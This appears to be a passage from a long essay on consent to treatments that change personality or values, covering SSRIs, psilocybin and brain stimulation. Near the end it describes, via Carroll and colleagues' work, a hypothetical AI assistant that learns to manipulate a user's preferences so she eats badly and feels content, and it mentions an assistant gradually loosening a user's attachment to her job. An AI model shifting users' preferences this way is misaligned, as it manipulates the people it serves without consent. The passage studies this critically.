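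This result counts against a general effect on personality, though not decisively. On one of the two questionnaires, neuroticism fell in the drug group and rose slightly in the placebo group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09), but it is in the direction Tang and colleagues would predict. The dose was modest, and several volunteers had little of the drug in their blood. Knorr and colleagues also cite two smaller trials in healthy people, one of which found that four weeks of paroxetine made people more sociable and reduced negative feelings. Perhaps SSRIs mainly change people who are very anxious to begin with.

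All these trials relied on patients' descriptions of their own traits, and no one asked the patients whether they now wanted different things. Tess's case suggests how traits and preferences might be connected, since a woman who worries less about letting people down may choose different friends and work fewer evenings.

### Emotional blunting

Other patients report emotional blunting, which is closer to the opposite of Tess's liveliness. They feel both pleasant and unpleasant emotions less strongly, and may say they are numb, flat or detached. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, distinguishes blunting, which can occur without low mood, from lingering depression, in which low mood persists, and from apathy, which is mainly a loss of initiative.

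Estimates of how often emotional blunting happens vary widely. Goodwin, Price and colleagues surveyed 669 depressed patients online for *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments* (2017), and 46 percent reported it, including 52 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women. De las Cuevas cites two other surveys, in which about 60 percent of 1,829 antidepressant users and 71 percent of 953 reported blunting. He warns that people choose whether to answer such surveys and may misremember what they felt. The higher figures may therefore reflect who responds to questions on side effects more than the experience of the average patient.

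Surveys also can't easily show that the drug is responsible. In Goodwin's sample, patients with higher anxiety and depression scores reported more blunting, as one would expect if the illness caused some of it. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, describe blunting as a common symptom in people with depression. Two of the three worked for Lundbeck, which makes antidepressants, and two of Goodwin's three co-authors worked for a research institute of the drug company Servier. Drug companies have a reason to attribute blunting to the illness, although that explanation may well be partly correct.

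The experiment by Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, is therefore more useful than another survey. They gave 32 healthy volunteers 20 milligrams of escitalopram a day for at least three weeks and 34 others a placebo. The volunteers then did a long series of tests, including two games that required learning from rewards. In one game, the option that usually paid off stopped doing so partway through. In the other, a given first choice usually, but not always, led to the same second stage, where the player might win a reward.

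The researchers estimated each group's reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly past rewards and punishments affect a person's next choice. It was lower in the escitalopram group in both games. In the two-stage game, volunteers on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. The groups did not differ significantly in attention, memory or the other abilities tested. Langley and colleagues suggest the weaker response to reward may explain part of the blunting patients describe.

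The effect was subtle. In the game where the winning option changed, the groups did not differ on ordinary measures such as the number of errors. The researchers found a difference only after fitting a mathematical model of learning to the volunteers' choices, and the range of plausible values for that difference extended nearly to zero. An imaging study with the same design, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025), found that the drug reduced learning from punishment, whereas Langley and colleagues found no change in how fast people learned from either reward or punishment. Playing a laboratory game is also very different from feeling nothing at a daughter's wedding. Still, the volunteers had no depression that could explain the difference.

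Patients disagree about whether emotional blunting is bad. Some of those De las Cuevas describes feel "less like oneself", while others are glad of a rest from overwhelming anxiety or rumination. The same patient can welcome the numbness in a crisis and resent it a year after she has recovered. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* cites a study of 316 patients in which 35 percent stopped treatment because of blunting.

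### Sexual side effects that outlast the drug

SSRIs commonly dull sexual desire and response, more often than researchers first estimated. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, trials before approval found rates of 2 to 16 percent. When other researchers interviewed 1,022 outpatients with previously normal sexual function, 62 percent of the men and 57 percent of the women reported problems. Many people evidently don't mention such problems until asked.

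Some patients report genital numbness, weak or pleasureless orgasms and loss of desire that continue after they stop taking the drug. *Post-SSRI sexual dysfunction* describes how slowly this was officially recognised. The British medicines regulator says it received its first report of a sexual problem continuing after treatment in 1991, for fluoxetine (Prozac). The condition first appeared in the medical literature in 2006, and in 2011 the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, amended the American product information to warn that sexual side effects might persist. *Cutting the First Turf to Heal Post-SSRI Sexual Dysfunction* records that the European Medicines Agency recognised the condition in 2019. One report in 1991 proved very little, so some delay was reasonable, but patients who started Prozac in the 2000s could not have learned of this risk from its American label.

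Nobody knows how common lasting sexual dysfunction after antidepressants is. *Persistent adverse effects of antidepressants* cites a survey in which 34 percent of respondents possibly had it and 4.3 percent very probably did, so estimates depend heavily on which group one counts. Some doctors have suggested that the symptoms are returning depression, which can also reduce desire. But similar problems occur while people take the drugs, and male rats given SSRIs in adolescence also show lasting sexual impairment. Cardoso and Mota (2025), in *Irreversible antidepressant-induced sexual dysfunction*, still call the condition under-recognised and understudied.

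For *It's taken away the most fundamental things about being human*, Brugi, Budd and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people in the UK who have the condition. The participants described feeling emotionally numb, and they distrusted professionals, who had dismissed them or failed to listen. One of the study's three themes is "a changed me". We can't learn from ten people who already have the condition how often doctors mention it when they first prescribe antidepressants. A representative survey of new patients would answer that better.

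Under *Montgomery*, the case for warning patients seems strong, because a small chance of losing sexual feeling for years would matter to most people deciding whether to take a drug, especially for mild depression. A doctor may fear that a warning will frighten a depressed patient away from treatment she needs, but the justices in *Montgomery* did not accept a similar reason for the obstetrician's silence.

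### Can a chosen change be one's own?

Tess's case left Kramer with a question about authenticity, or being true to oneself. If she was herself only on Prozac, who had she been for the previous thirty years? Bioethicists have argued about cases like hers ever since.

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, worries that such drugs can cut people off from their own lives. He spoke about them to the US President's Council on Bioethics in the session *Happiness and Sadness* (2002). Unhappiness can be an accurate response to one's circumstances, and a drug that removes it may leave those circumstances unchanged. Kramer himself imagined such a case. A woman much like Tess, who doesn't fully realise how badly her family abused and neglected her, sees a doctor in a health system that values economy over thoroughness. She leaves with only Prozac. She may well feel better, but she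 is no closer to understanding why she was unhappy.

In *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, Elliott adds that people's unease is often less about the technology than about the desires it serves. He explains this through the philosopher Charles Taylor's ideas about the modern self, particularly the need for recognition from others, the ideal of authenticity and the habit of treating everything as a means to an end. Tess's story offers some support. On Prozac she became more popular with men, negotiated better and earned a large pay rise, which is roughly what the people around her would have wanted.

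David DeGrazia replied in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that a person can be true to herself while transforming herself. He argues that part of living is deciding who to become and trying to become that person, so the self isn't simply "waiting to be discovered". Huang (2015) explains that, on this view, authenticity comes from self-creation, so people should be free to pursue their ideals even if their personalities change dramatically. Huang thinks Elliott's argument from identity has problems that may be hard to solve.

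Some of the disagreement is about what "authenticity" means. *Controversy about the concept of authenticity*, an overview by the German ethics centre DRZE, cites work by Erik Parens on the different meanings that critics and supporters of enhancement give the word. If being authentic means staying in touch with the facts of one's life, Kramer's imagined patient loses something even if she chose the drug. If it means living by one's own choices, her authenticity depends on whether she chose the change.

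DeGrazia's view fits the consent test better than Elliott's, but it defends only changes that people choose. Tess's second course of Prozac qualifies because she knew what she was asking for. Her first does not clearly qualify, because she was trying to end a depression and the new personality was a welcome surprise. A patient who becomes numb without warning has chosen even less, and neither philosopher's view gives much reason to call that numbness her own. Prior consent would answer DeGrazia's concern but only part of Elliott's, because someone can knowingly agree to a drug that makes a bad life bearable.

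### Telling the drug from the mood

Electrodes can change a person within minutes, while a doctor is adjusting the device. Antidepressants take weeks to work, while the patient is at home. She may have started therapy or left a bad job in the same month, which could also explain some of the change. Even Tess's unusually obvious transformation took two weeks. Slower changes are easier to miss, and the same may be true when an AI assistant influences someone over many months.

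Langley's experiment gives a rough idea of how hard it can be for people to tell that they are taking an antidepressant. At the end, 53 percent of the volunteers on escitalopram correctly guessed that they had taken it, while 15.6 percent of the placebo group wrongly guessed that they had. Nearly half of those on the drug did not identify it, even after three weeks on a full dose. Their choices in the games had shifted, but on the questionnaires, which also covered mood and personality, the only significant difference between the groups was that the escitalopram group had more difficulty with orgasm.

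The problem is harder for depressed patients, because depression can flatten feelings too. According to De las Cuevas, a doctor who takes blunting for leftover depression may raise the dose and make the blunting worse, while one who treats it purely as a side effect may stop the drug and risk a relapse. The on/off check is also harder than with a stimulator, because stopping the drug can cause withdrawal symptoms and the patient may have to wait months to learn how she feels without it. When Tess said she was slipping, Kramer couldn't tell whether her depression or her old temperament was returning.

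Because antidepressants are so common, few people look for these changes. Consumption across OECD countries rose by about 50 percent between 2011 and 2021, and *Estimating the risk of irreversible post-SSRI sexual dysfunction* cites data suggesting that more than one in eight Americans have used an antidepressant. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *30 Years of Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist interviewing Kramer asked whether doctors of his own generation would notice the changes in temperament that Kramer described.

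Routine renewal also extends treatment beyond what the patient originally agreed to. A patient who accepts some numbness to get through a terrible winter hasn't agreed to it for the next five years, and De las Cuevas recommends that doctors ask about numbness systematically during long-term treatment. But a blunted patient may truthfully answer that she doesn't mind it, because blunting makes her care less about everything. To get around this, doctors could ask patients before treatment, as the Cleveland researchers did, which qualities they most fear losing. If a patient wrote at her first appointment that she loves singing in a choir, her doctor could later ask whether she still goes.

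## Can you consent to a psychedelic treatment whose effects you cannot imagine?

A patient who grows emotionally numb on an antidepressant can tell her doctor, lower the dose and see whether her feelings return. Psilocybin has most of its effect in one afternoon, so a patient has to make nearly all her decisions about it beforehand. The debate over whether she can make them properly starts from L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014).

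### Vampires and first children

Paul imagines that someone offers you the chance to become a vampire. You have never been one, so you can't compare what your life is like now with what it would be like as a vampire. You would also come to care about different things. Jacobs, who applies Paul's argument to psychedelic therapy, adds that a keen sunbather or a committed vegan would find their old tastes repugnant after becoming a vampire.

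Paul's realistic example is having a first child. People who have babysat for years still say they didn't learn from it what having their own child would be like, partly because so much depends on which child they get. Parents may also find that their careers or social lives matter less to them than before.

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core values or her sense of who she is. Tasting durian, a tropical fruit, for the first time is epistemically transformative, because nobody can learn the taste from a book, but it leaves most people's values unchanged. When Paul just calls an experience transformative, she usually means that it is both.

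Both kinds of transformation interfere with an ordinary way of making decisions, which is to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply that by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose an operation has a 90 percent chance of ending your knee pain and a 10 percent chance of leaving it as it is. You know roughly what both outcomes are like, so you can do the sum. If you can't imagine an outcome, you may know how likely it is but not how good it would be. If the outcome would change your values, you could use either how good it looks to you now or how good it will look to you after the change.

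Paul and Jacobs both see problems with relying on people who have already been through such a change, though asking them seems natural. Paul objects that someone who has a child against her own wishes, because surveys show that parents are satisfied, has let experts decide for her. Jacobs says that even if no vampire regretted the change, this would be less reassuring than it sounds, because vampires would be judging vampire life by vampire values. Their approval would have the usual weakness of retrospective endorsement, however many of them approved.

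### How much do people change?

The claim that people can't imagine a psychedelic experience beforehand is based mostly on testimony, which seems like the right kind of evidence for it. People describe losing the boundary between themselves and the world, or feeling certain of something without evidence, and they often add that words don't capture the experience.

*A Transformative Trip?* (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews conducted in 2023 with 26 people who had attended retreats offering psilocybin or ayahuasca, a brew that contains the psychedelic DMT. Twenty of them described experiences or insights that they seemingly could not have had in any other way. One woman felt she was going through labour, and realised during it how much she resented her mother. Afterwards she phoned her mother to say that she loved and forgave her. Another participant learned that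 she was loved, and said that if a friend had told her so she would have answered "Whatever." A consent form could list all these ordinary facts, but people say they couldn't have felt them so strongly beforehand.

Researchers have had more trouble establishing that psychedelics change people's values. The best-known result concerns openness, a personality trait that covers curiosity, sensitivity to art and attention to one's own feelings. MacLean and colleagues (2011) studied 52 healthy people with no previous psychedelic use, who had up to four sessions with varying doses of psilocybin. According to the review *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*, their openness was higher one to two months later and still higher at 14 months. This was striking because psychologists normally expect adult personality to be fairly stable.

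The finding by MacLean's team has held up unevenly. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* points out that the team pooled two placebo-controlled trials with different dosing, and that the original trial's result was not significant. Another team found that openness had increased six months after psilocybin, but that study had no placebo group. In the same team's placebo-controlled trial, openness had not changed significantly after a month, although conscientiousness had increased.

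Depressed patients also become more open after psilocybin, but they may do so on other drugs too. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a randomised trial that compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, the SSRI that Langley gave to healthy volunteers. After six weeks, the estimated rise in openness was 0.23 in the psilocybin group and 0.28 in the escitalopram group. Neuroticism fell in both groups, but further on psilocybin (0.63 against 0.38). Perhaps both drugs alter temperament, or perhaps people become more open when a depression lifts. Either way, a rise in openness is poor evidence that the trip itself changed the patient's personality. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients who had more insight during the session later showed a larger fall in neuroticism and a larger rise in extraversion, but none of the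 measures of a peak experience correlated with changes in openness.

Good trials that measure changes in values are even scarcer. According to *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (January 2026), researchers have documented shifts in personal values after psilocybin but have little placebo-controlled evidence about them. The study compares psilocybin with placebo and explores whether the experience during the session explains later changes.

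Jacobs cites rough figures from an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies. Eighteen percent of participants said their values had changed for the better, and 5 percent said for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25 percent and 7 percent. On each measure, most participants therefore reported no such change, and there was roughly one unwelcome change for every four welcome ones.

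Some changes are hard to explain as recovery from an illness. Jacobs mentions a patient who took up a vegetarian diet and kept to it, which isn't a known result of feeling less depressed. He also describes a psilocybin study of smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times. Those who succeeded often later considered quitting one of the least important effects of the study. Some participants who didn't quit also reported changes in their lives.

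Psychedelics may also change beliefs about the nature of reality. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) report two studies, one online and one within a controlled clinical trial. After taking a psychedelic, people moved away from physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* describes the shift as towards panpsychism, which holds that mind is present throughout nature, and towards fatalism. But the same commentary reports that a later study by Nayak and colleagues found little or no change in such beliefs. Both teams measured their participants' beliefs before and after, so we can't dismiss either result as a survey taken at a single moment.

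*Navigating groundlessness* cites a survey with a more dramatic result, in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT said they were no longer atheists. The survey relied on respondents' recollections, and people who had converted were presumably more likely to respond. Still, a devout or firmly secular patient would want to know about even a small chance of such a change of belief.

The retreat interviews addressed change most directly. Of the 26 participants, 13 reported a change in their values, 18 in their desires and 19 in their behaviour, but only 10 in their beliefs. One man had ended long friendships because they felt stuck in the past. Another had organised his life around earning money and was now studying for a master's degree in psychology. A third participant had been drinking since age 17 and could once hardly imagine giving it up, but psilocybin had made alcohol "irrelevant".

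Both the study's sample and its criteria favoured finding transformation. Twenty-one participants had gone to a retreat for personal development, and 19 to treat their own depression, trauma or other troubles. Many came to the study through the organisations that run the retreats. People who had attended several were asked about the experiences that had affected them most. One change of any of five kinds counted as a personal transformation, and seven participants reported just one. Someone who told the interviewers "I'm the same person with different habits" could therefore count as transformed. Several others said they had gone back to an earlier self or could finally act on values they had always held, much as de Haan's OCD patients did after brain stimulation.

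Nobody checked these interview accounts with people who knew the participants. Caporuscio, in *The trip is not the transformation*, mentions a study of ayahuasca retreats in which friends and family did not observe the inner transformation that participants described. She also sees a pattern of people announcing radical new values and returning to their old behaviour within weeks.

An early psilocybin study suggests otherwise. Griffiths and colleagues gave one dose to 30 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen, and *Defining Transformative Experiences* reports that the lasting changes the volunteers described at follow-up agreed with what people in their communities said about them. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* notes that all the volunteers took part in religious or spiritual activities, more than half of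 them daily, and that they spent eight hours in preparatory meetings where the researchers conveyed that the session could increase their insight.

The two findings may be compatible, because the drugs and the settings differed. Relatives can also judge some changes better than others. If a man says he has become more patient but his wife hasn't noticed, he is probably mistaken. But she may have had no chance to see whether he still fears death.

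### Why Jacobs thinks disclosure can't close the gap

Jacobs accepts that the evidence for lasting change is preliminary. He thinks it is consistent enough across research centres and conditions for doctors to take the possibility seriously, and plenty of others agree. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a review of the ethics literature, cites eleven papers, his among them, on how unpredictable effects and long-term changes complicate disclosure. His own conclusion is stronger than most. He argues as follows:

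1. To give informed consent, a patient must understand the material facts about the treatment.
2. A lasting change in her values, relationships or outlook is a material fact.
3. She can't know what the psychedelic experience is like, or what it would be like to live with the values it might give her, until she has been through it.
4. She therefore can't compare the treatment with her alternatives by asking which suits her values. She can only guess.
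5. Informed consent exists partly to help patients make exactly that comparison, so nobody can give it, in the full sense, before a first psychedelic treatment.

Jacobs distinguishes this from ordinary medical uncertainty. A patient choosing between two operations doesn't know which outcome she will get, but she can think about each possible outcome and ask how she would cope. He says that a patient considering psilocybin can't do this, and that more facts won't enable her to.

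The ethicists Smith and Sisti proposed that doctors tell patients things like "you may become more spiritual", and Smith and Appelbaum suggested conversations with former patients. Jacobs wants doctors to do both, but he doesn't think this removes the difficulty. He compares talking to someone who has had the treatment to asking a Carthusian monk what it is like to commit to near-total silence for life. You would learn a lot but still not know what the experience is like.

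Jacobs thinks better disclosure can make the patient's permission valid, because patients who receive it generally understand enough to meet medicine's standard for permission. On his account, a doctor who gives psilocybin to such a patient hasn't trespassed on her. But the doctor has still failed, through no fault of his own, to help her choose what fits her values.

Jacobs argues that nobody can be obliged to obtain the fuller kind of consent, because nobody can obtain it. Doctors already treat unconscious patients in emergencies without consent, and there are other ways to make a treatment legitimate. He would rename the patient's agreement from "informed consent" to something like "reflective commitment". He would also have doctors warn patients that the illness they came in with may come to seem a minor part of the story.

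People marry and move abroad without knowing what it will be like, and we still accept their consent. Jacobs replies that consent to marriage needn't meet medicine's stricter standard, because a husband isn't his wife's doctor. Fertility treatment and gender-affirming surgery can also transform a person, but he argues that those patients seek the transformation, whereas a depressed patient would be satisfied with relief from her symptoms alone. He admits that this contrast may be too sharp, since some psychedelic treatments, such as those for terror in the face of a terminal illness, may work by changing a patient's outlook.

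He treats the strangeness of the trip and the strangeness of the new values as one obstacle, and the evidence suggests they should be considered separately. Few people can imagine what it is like for their sense of self to dissolve. But the values people report afterwards are mostly ordinary ones, such as spending more time with family, drinking less or taking an interest in religion. Unlike someone deciding whether to become a vampire, a patient has met people who live this way and may have an opinion of them. She still can't know from the inside what it would be like to be the religious member of her family, but she can say whether she would mind.

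### Villiger: the patient knows what she wants to leave

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, accepts Jacobs's demanding standard of informed consent but argues that many patients can meet it. He starts from another of Paul's cases, in which a saxophonist who has been blind from birth is considering surgery that would let him see. The man has built his music and his life around sound and touch. Sight might improve his life or wreck it, and he can't tell which. Villiger says a severely depressed patient is in a different position because she already knows that she doesn't want to go on living as she does now.

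He borrows the structure of his argument from the philosopher Rachel McKinnon's account of gender transition. For many trans people, she argues, staying as they are almost certainly means being unhappy. Transition could leave them happy or unhappy, and they don't know the odds. Because it can hardly make things worse and might make them much better, choosing it is rational even though they can't imagine the result. In the same way, a patient who can't imagine the effects of psilocybin can still compare it with a depression she knows very well.

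The comparison only works if the treatment is unlikely to make things worse, so Villiger needs data. He cites a meta-analysis in which 57 percent of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45 percent went into remission. Fewer than 1 percent of the participants at two research centres (250 people at one and 110 at the other) had negative symptoms after their sessions. Paul uses the term "reflective replacement" for relying on figures like these instead of one's own imagination. She allows it when the science is clear enough, as when someone turns down heroin without trying it.

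Villiger stresses that these numbers come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. He expects the balance of benefit and risk to get worse in ordinary clinics. Jacobs mentions a trial for treatment-resistant depression in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour, and suggests that the disappointment of not being helped by a much-praised treatment could add to hopelessness.

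A larger gap in the calculation is that Villiger's figures for harm count only bad symptoms, and a patient can come home with no bad symptoms and with values she would have hated. In the pooled analysis Jacobs cites, 5 percent said their values had changed for the worse, several times the rate of harm that Villiger enters. Even that figure leaves out people who now approve of a change they would once have dreaded. A patient who wants to escape depression may know very little about which other changes would suit her, and she hasn't thereby agreed to lose her faith or her oldest friends.

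Villiger's further claim that the patient needs a personally transformative experience to escape is doubtful. The trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram found no significant difference in their antidepressant effects, so a patient who hasn't yet tried an ordinary antidepressant may have a way out that she can imagine much more easily. His argument is strongest for people who have tried the alternatives and are still very ill, and these are the patients he mainly has in mind.

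He doubts that it covers smokers. He thinks few of them find life as a smoker unbearable, because the smokers in the psilocybin study later ranked quitting among its least important results. He recommends that they try other methods first. The recommendation is sensible, but the ranking is weak support for it. The participants had failed to quit about seven times and then volunteered for an experimental drug trial, which suggests that smoking bothered them a good deal. They may have ranked quitting low afterwards because the drug had changed what they thought was important.

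### Kious, Peterson and McGuire: nothing so special about psychedelics

Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, think the worry is overstated. They point out that every experience, including appendicitis and a knee replacement, teaches something that a person couldn't have known without it, and that people manage by comparing new experiences with familiar ones. For example, a nurse tells a child that the injection will feel like a little pinch. Someone considering a psychedelic session can read first-hand accounts, and if those vary wildly, the doctor can tell her so. Psychedelics can change a person's values, but so can a conversation with a stranger or a great novel. The paper concludes that being transformative is a matter of degree, and that a concept that applies to everything isn't useful for telling experiences apart.

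That conclusion goes too far. Many important distinctions are matters of degree, and patients care a great deal whether a drug has a small or a large chance of altering their convictions. When Sisti presents their paper in *Introduction to the Special Section on Psychedelics Research and Treatment*, he notes that most medicines, by contrast, don't change a person's basic moral values or commitments and aren't intended to.

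Their stronger objection is that Jacobs's argument proves too much. It would also rule out informed consent to antidepressants, psychotherapy, brain stimulation and amputation, and they think patients can obviously consent to those. Patients' reports support the comparison. The woman with OCD who suddenly wanted sex all the time could hardly have imagined that beforehand, and neither could Tess have imagined going on three dates a weekend. But the comparison could also support Jacobs. If patients choose brain stimulation without being able to judge how its effects would fit their values, then surgeons have the same problem as psychedelic therapists and have been less troubled by it. Jacobs says he means his argument to apply to any treatment that transforms people.

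Kious and colleagues also describe a doctor who tells her patient everything she knows about a diabetes drug. Neither of them knows that a toxin has contaminated the supply, and the drug poisons him. They argue that his consent was still valid because consent requires the doctor to do all she reasonably can to support a good choice, and she did. On this view, deep uncertainty about a treatment doesn't invalidate consent to it.

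Jacobs could agree with almost all of this. The doctor had permission and did no wrong. But Jacobs would add that the patient ended up with something he would have refused, so the conversation didn't achieve its other purpose. Much of the dispute is about whether "informed consent" means an effort by the doctor or a result for the patient. A court deciding whether to blame the doctor would probably look at the effort, but the patient cares more about the result.

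Kious and colleagues' best point is that a patient can use her present values to judge a set of possible futures, including futures in which she would value other things. This is a reply to Jacobs, who worries that choosing a transformation means setting aside your own values in favour of ones you don't yet have. People make such judgements all the time. Someone who doesn't care about his health, but wishes he did, acts on a meta-preference when he joins a gym in the hope that he will come to care.

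One of the three authors mentions in passing that they never want to have a psychedelic experience, mainly because they are content with their present values and don't want them to move in the direction psychedelics would probably push them. This author can't imagine the experience, but the choice still fits their values. If a person can refuse because of how their values would probably shift, then someone who would welcome the same shift can accept because of it. Both need a fair description of which values tend to change and how often, and the research on this is thin.

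Kious and colleagues complained that no study had measured whether psychedelic experiences meet Paul's definition. The retreat interviews, on which McGuire also worked, were an attempt to do so. All 20 participants who described insights they could not have reached otherwise also reported at least one kind of personal change. Twenty-one of the 26 participants said they had been able to make an informed decision, usually because they had read widely or questioned the organisers. Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues consider this relevant to whether consent is possible, and it does suggest that participants didn't feel ambushed.

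But the participants gave this verdict after their retreats. One woman had listened to podcasts, watched videos and read a book about ayahuasca, then had two dark experiences in three days, after the leader pressed her to take a second cup. She came home less anxious, more confrontational and more "cold-hearted", which she didn't like. She said the experience had been nothing like what she had read, but that her research had still prepared her to decide. It seems that people can feel informed even when they were wrong about nearly everything that mattered.

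### Caporuscio: the change comes later

In *Transient or transformative?* (2026), Caporuscio argues that psychedelic change happens in two steps, not in a single experience that rewrites a person. The session gives the patient a vivid new way of seeing things, but lasting change depends on the sober choices she makes over the following weeks about how to live and whom to spend time with. Caporuscio says Paul's example of falling in love fits this better than the vampire example, because falling in love takes a first conversation, a dinner, and a decision to call again. If the patient makes these choices with a clear head, she is continuous enough with the person who signed the consent form for the signature to count.

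Some of the retreat participants' experiences support her view. One woman sought help for depression, anxiety and trauma, felt very well informed, and gained useful insights. She then went back to her usual routine, and little changed. "I don't think I gave my life space to change," she said. Others planned beforehand what they wanted to work on and followed it up at home. If relapse into old habits is as common as Caporuscio thinks, most patients are less likely to become strangers to themselves than the vampire story implies, but they would also benefit less than the most enthusiastic testimonials suggest.

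Her account fits habits and relationships better than it fits beliefs and desires. Nobody decides over several weeks to stop believing that the world is purely physical. *Navigating groundlessness* reports interviews with people left in distress when a psychedelic experience upset their understanding of reality, and it is hard to describe that change as something they chose. The drinker who found alcohol irrelevant doesn't seem to have got there through a series of decisions either, though staying sober may have taken some.

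The patient may also not be thinking clearly. Villiger notes that researchers believe psychedelics make people more suggestible and more sensitive to their surroundings, possibly for some time after the drug wears off. A therapist who helps a patient make sense of her session in the following week could have more influence over her than either realises.

Even after the suggestibility has passed, a sober patient can still be reasoning from values that the session gave her. The man who ended his old friendships presumably did so one conversation at a time and could have stopped at any point. He ended them because they no longer felt connected in the way he wanted. Before the retreats, the same friendships may have satisfied him, and nobody asked him then whether he would mind losing them.

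## Whose judgement counts when the treatment itself changes the person's mind?

Nobody can go back and ask the man who ended his old friendships what he thought of them before he took psilocybin. But doctors in the Netherlands could once consult a patient in both states of mind, because his state depended on the setting of his brain stimulator.

### Clear-headed and disabled, or mobile and manic

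In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus three years earlier. The stimulation made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms grew much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) say that the margin between relieving those symptoms and causing mania narrowed as the disease progressed.

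He therefore had to choose between living with the stimulator on, able to move but manic and in need of psychiatric care, and living with it off, competent but severely disabled. He made the decision while it was off, and chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on.

The patient's prior consent was better than most. He had capacity when he decided, and he had lived in both conditions, unlike anyone facing a first operation or a first dose of psilocybin. His memory of the mania may have been patchy or flattering, but he knew about the debts.

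What he agreed to is more troubling than how he agreed to it. Most patients can change their minds later, but once his stimulator was on again, his doctors would not have regarded him as able to consent, so an objection from him would not have counted as withdrawing his agreement. To ask him again properly, they would have had to turn it off and bring back the disability he had chosen to escape.

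### Kraemer and Glannon on the same patient

Richter compares two ethicists who drew different lessons from the case. One of them, Kraemer, suggested in 2013 that the man may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic in that state and alienated without it. If so, the doctors' concern with competence missed what mattered to him, since someone can be legally incompetent and still feel more like himself.

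Glannon (2009) finds a paradox of autonomy in the case, because the man's autonomous decision "would make him lose his autonomy and capacity to subsequently choose" whether to continue the treatment or have others. On this reading, the fact that he used his power to decide in order to give it up matters much more than which state felt more like him.

Richter objects that Kraemer's account is speculative because it rests on her own interpretation and not on anything the patient said. The objection is fair, and the patient may have made his choice simply because he preferred being able to move. A person can put up with mania for that reason without believing that his manic self is his true self. Glannon's reading requires less guessing about the patient's feelings because it follows from the fact that stimulation took away his competence.

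But giving up future control isn't always a paradox. Someone who accepts a general anaesthetic gives it up for a few hours. Some psychiatric patients write a self-binding directive while they are well, which tells doctors how to treat them later even if they then object. Usually the aim is to get treatment for mania. This man also made his choice while competent, but he chose to accept mania for as long as he needed the stimulation.

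Richter thinks instructions written in advance could help when a patient falls into an untreatable mania and can no longer decide. But if a patient's personality changes and she stays competent, he argues that removing her device against her present wishes would be far too intrusive, even if she had asked for this before the operation.

That seems right as a rule about undoing a change, but it doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable. Suppose the woman whose assistant spent a year loosening her attachment to her job now likes her life. It would be wrong to push her back into answering email at midnight without her agreement, but it may also have been wrong to change her without asking. If her present contentment were enough to make the original change acceptable, a developer could justify any influence that left its users competent and pleased.

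### Gratitude afterwards

One argument for trusting the later judgement comes from psychiatry. Alan Stone's "thank-you" theory holds, roughly, that treating someone against his will can be justified if he will be grateful once he has recovered. The idea is appealing when a patient with severe psychosis refuses help he would ordinarily want.

The argument works best when treatment restores a judgement the patient used to have. If he valued his savings and his marriage for thirty years, tried to throw both away during a manic month, and valued them again afterwards, his gratitude for the treatment fits what he valued before the illness. Tess's approval of Prozac had no such history behind it, because the confidence she had when she approved of it was new. Gratitude without that history is weaker evidence that the change was good, since conspiracy theorists may also be grateful to whoever convinced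 them.

A patient can also be grateful for some parts of his treatment and not others. He may come to think that he needed to be in hospital and still resent how his doctors got him there. A researcher who asks only whether he needed treatment would miss the resentment, and a doctor who took his answer as permission would be claiming more permission than the patient gave.

### When an AI can change the judge

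Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the dispute into mathematical form. Micah Carroll and his co-authors Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan also worked on the 2022 proposal to penalise preference shifts caused by recommender systems. In the 2024 paper's opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

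Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action that affects the next state, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function never changes, so a step gets the same score whenever it is evaluated.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In this model, the person also has a "cognitive state", which determines how the AI's actions are scored. An action can change this state as well as the outside world. The cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, because present methods of learning what people want can't separate these. A change of score in the model therefore isn't always a preference shift.

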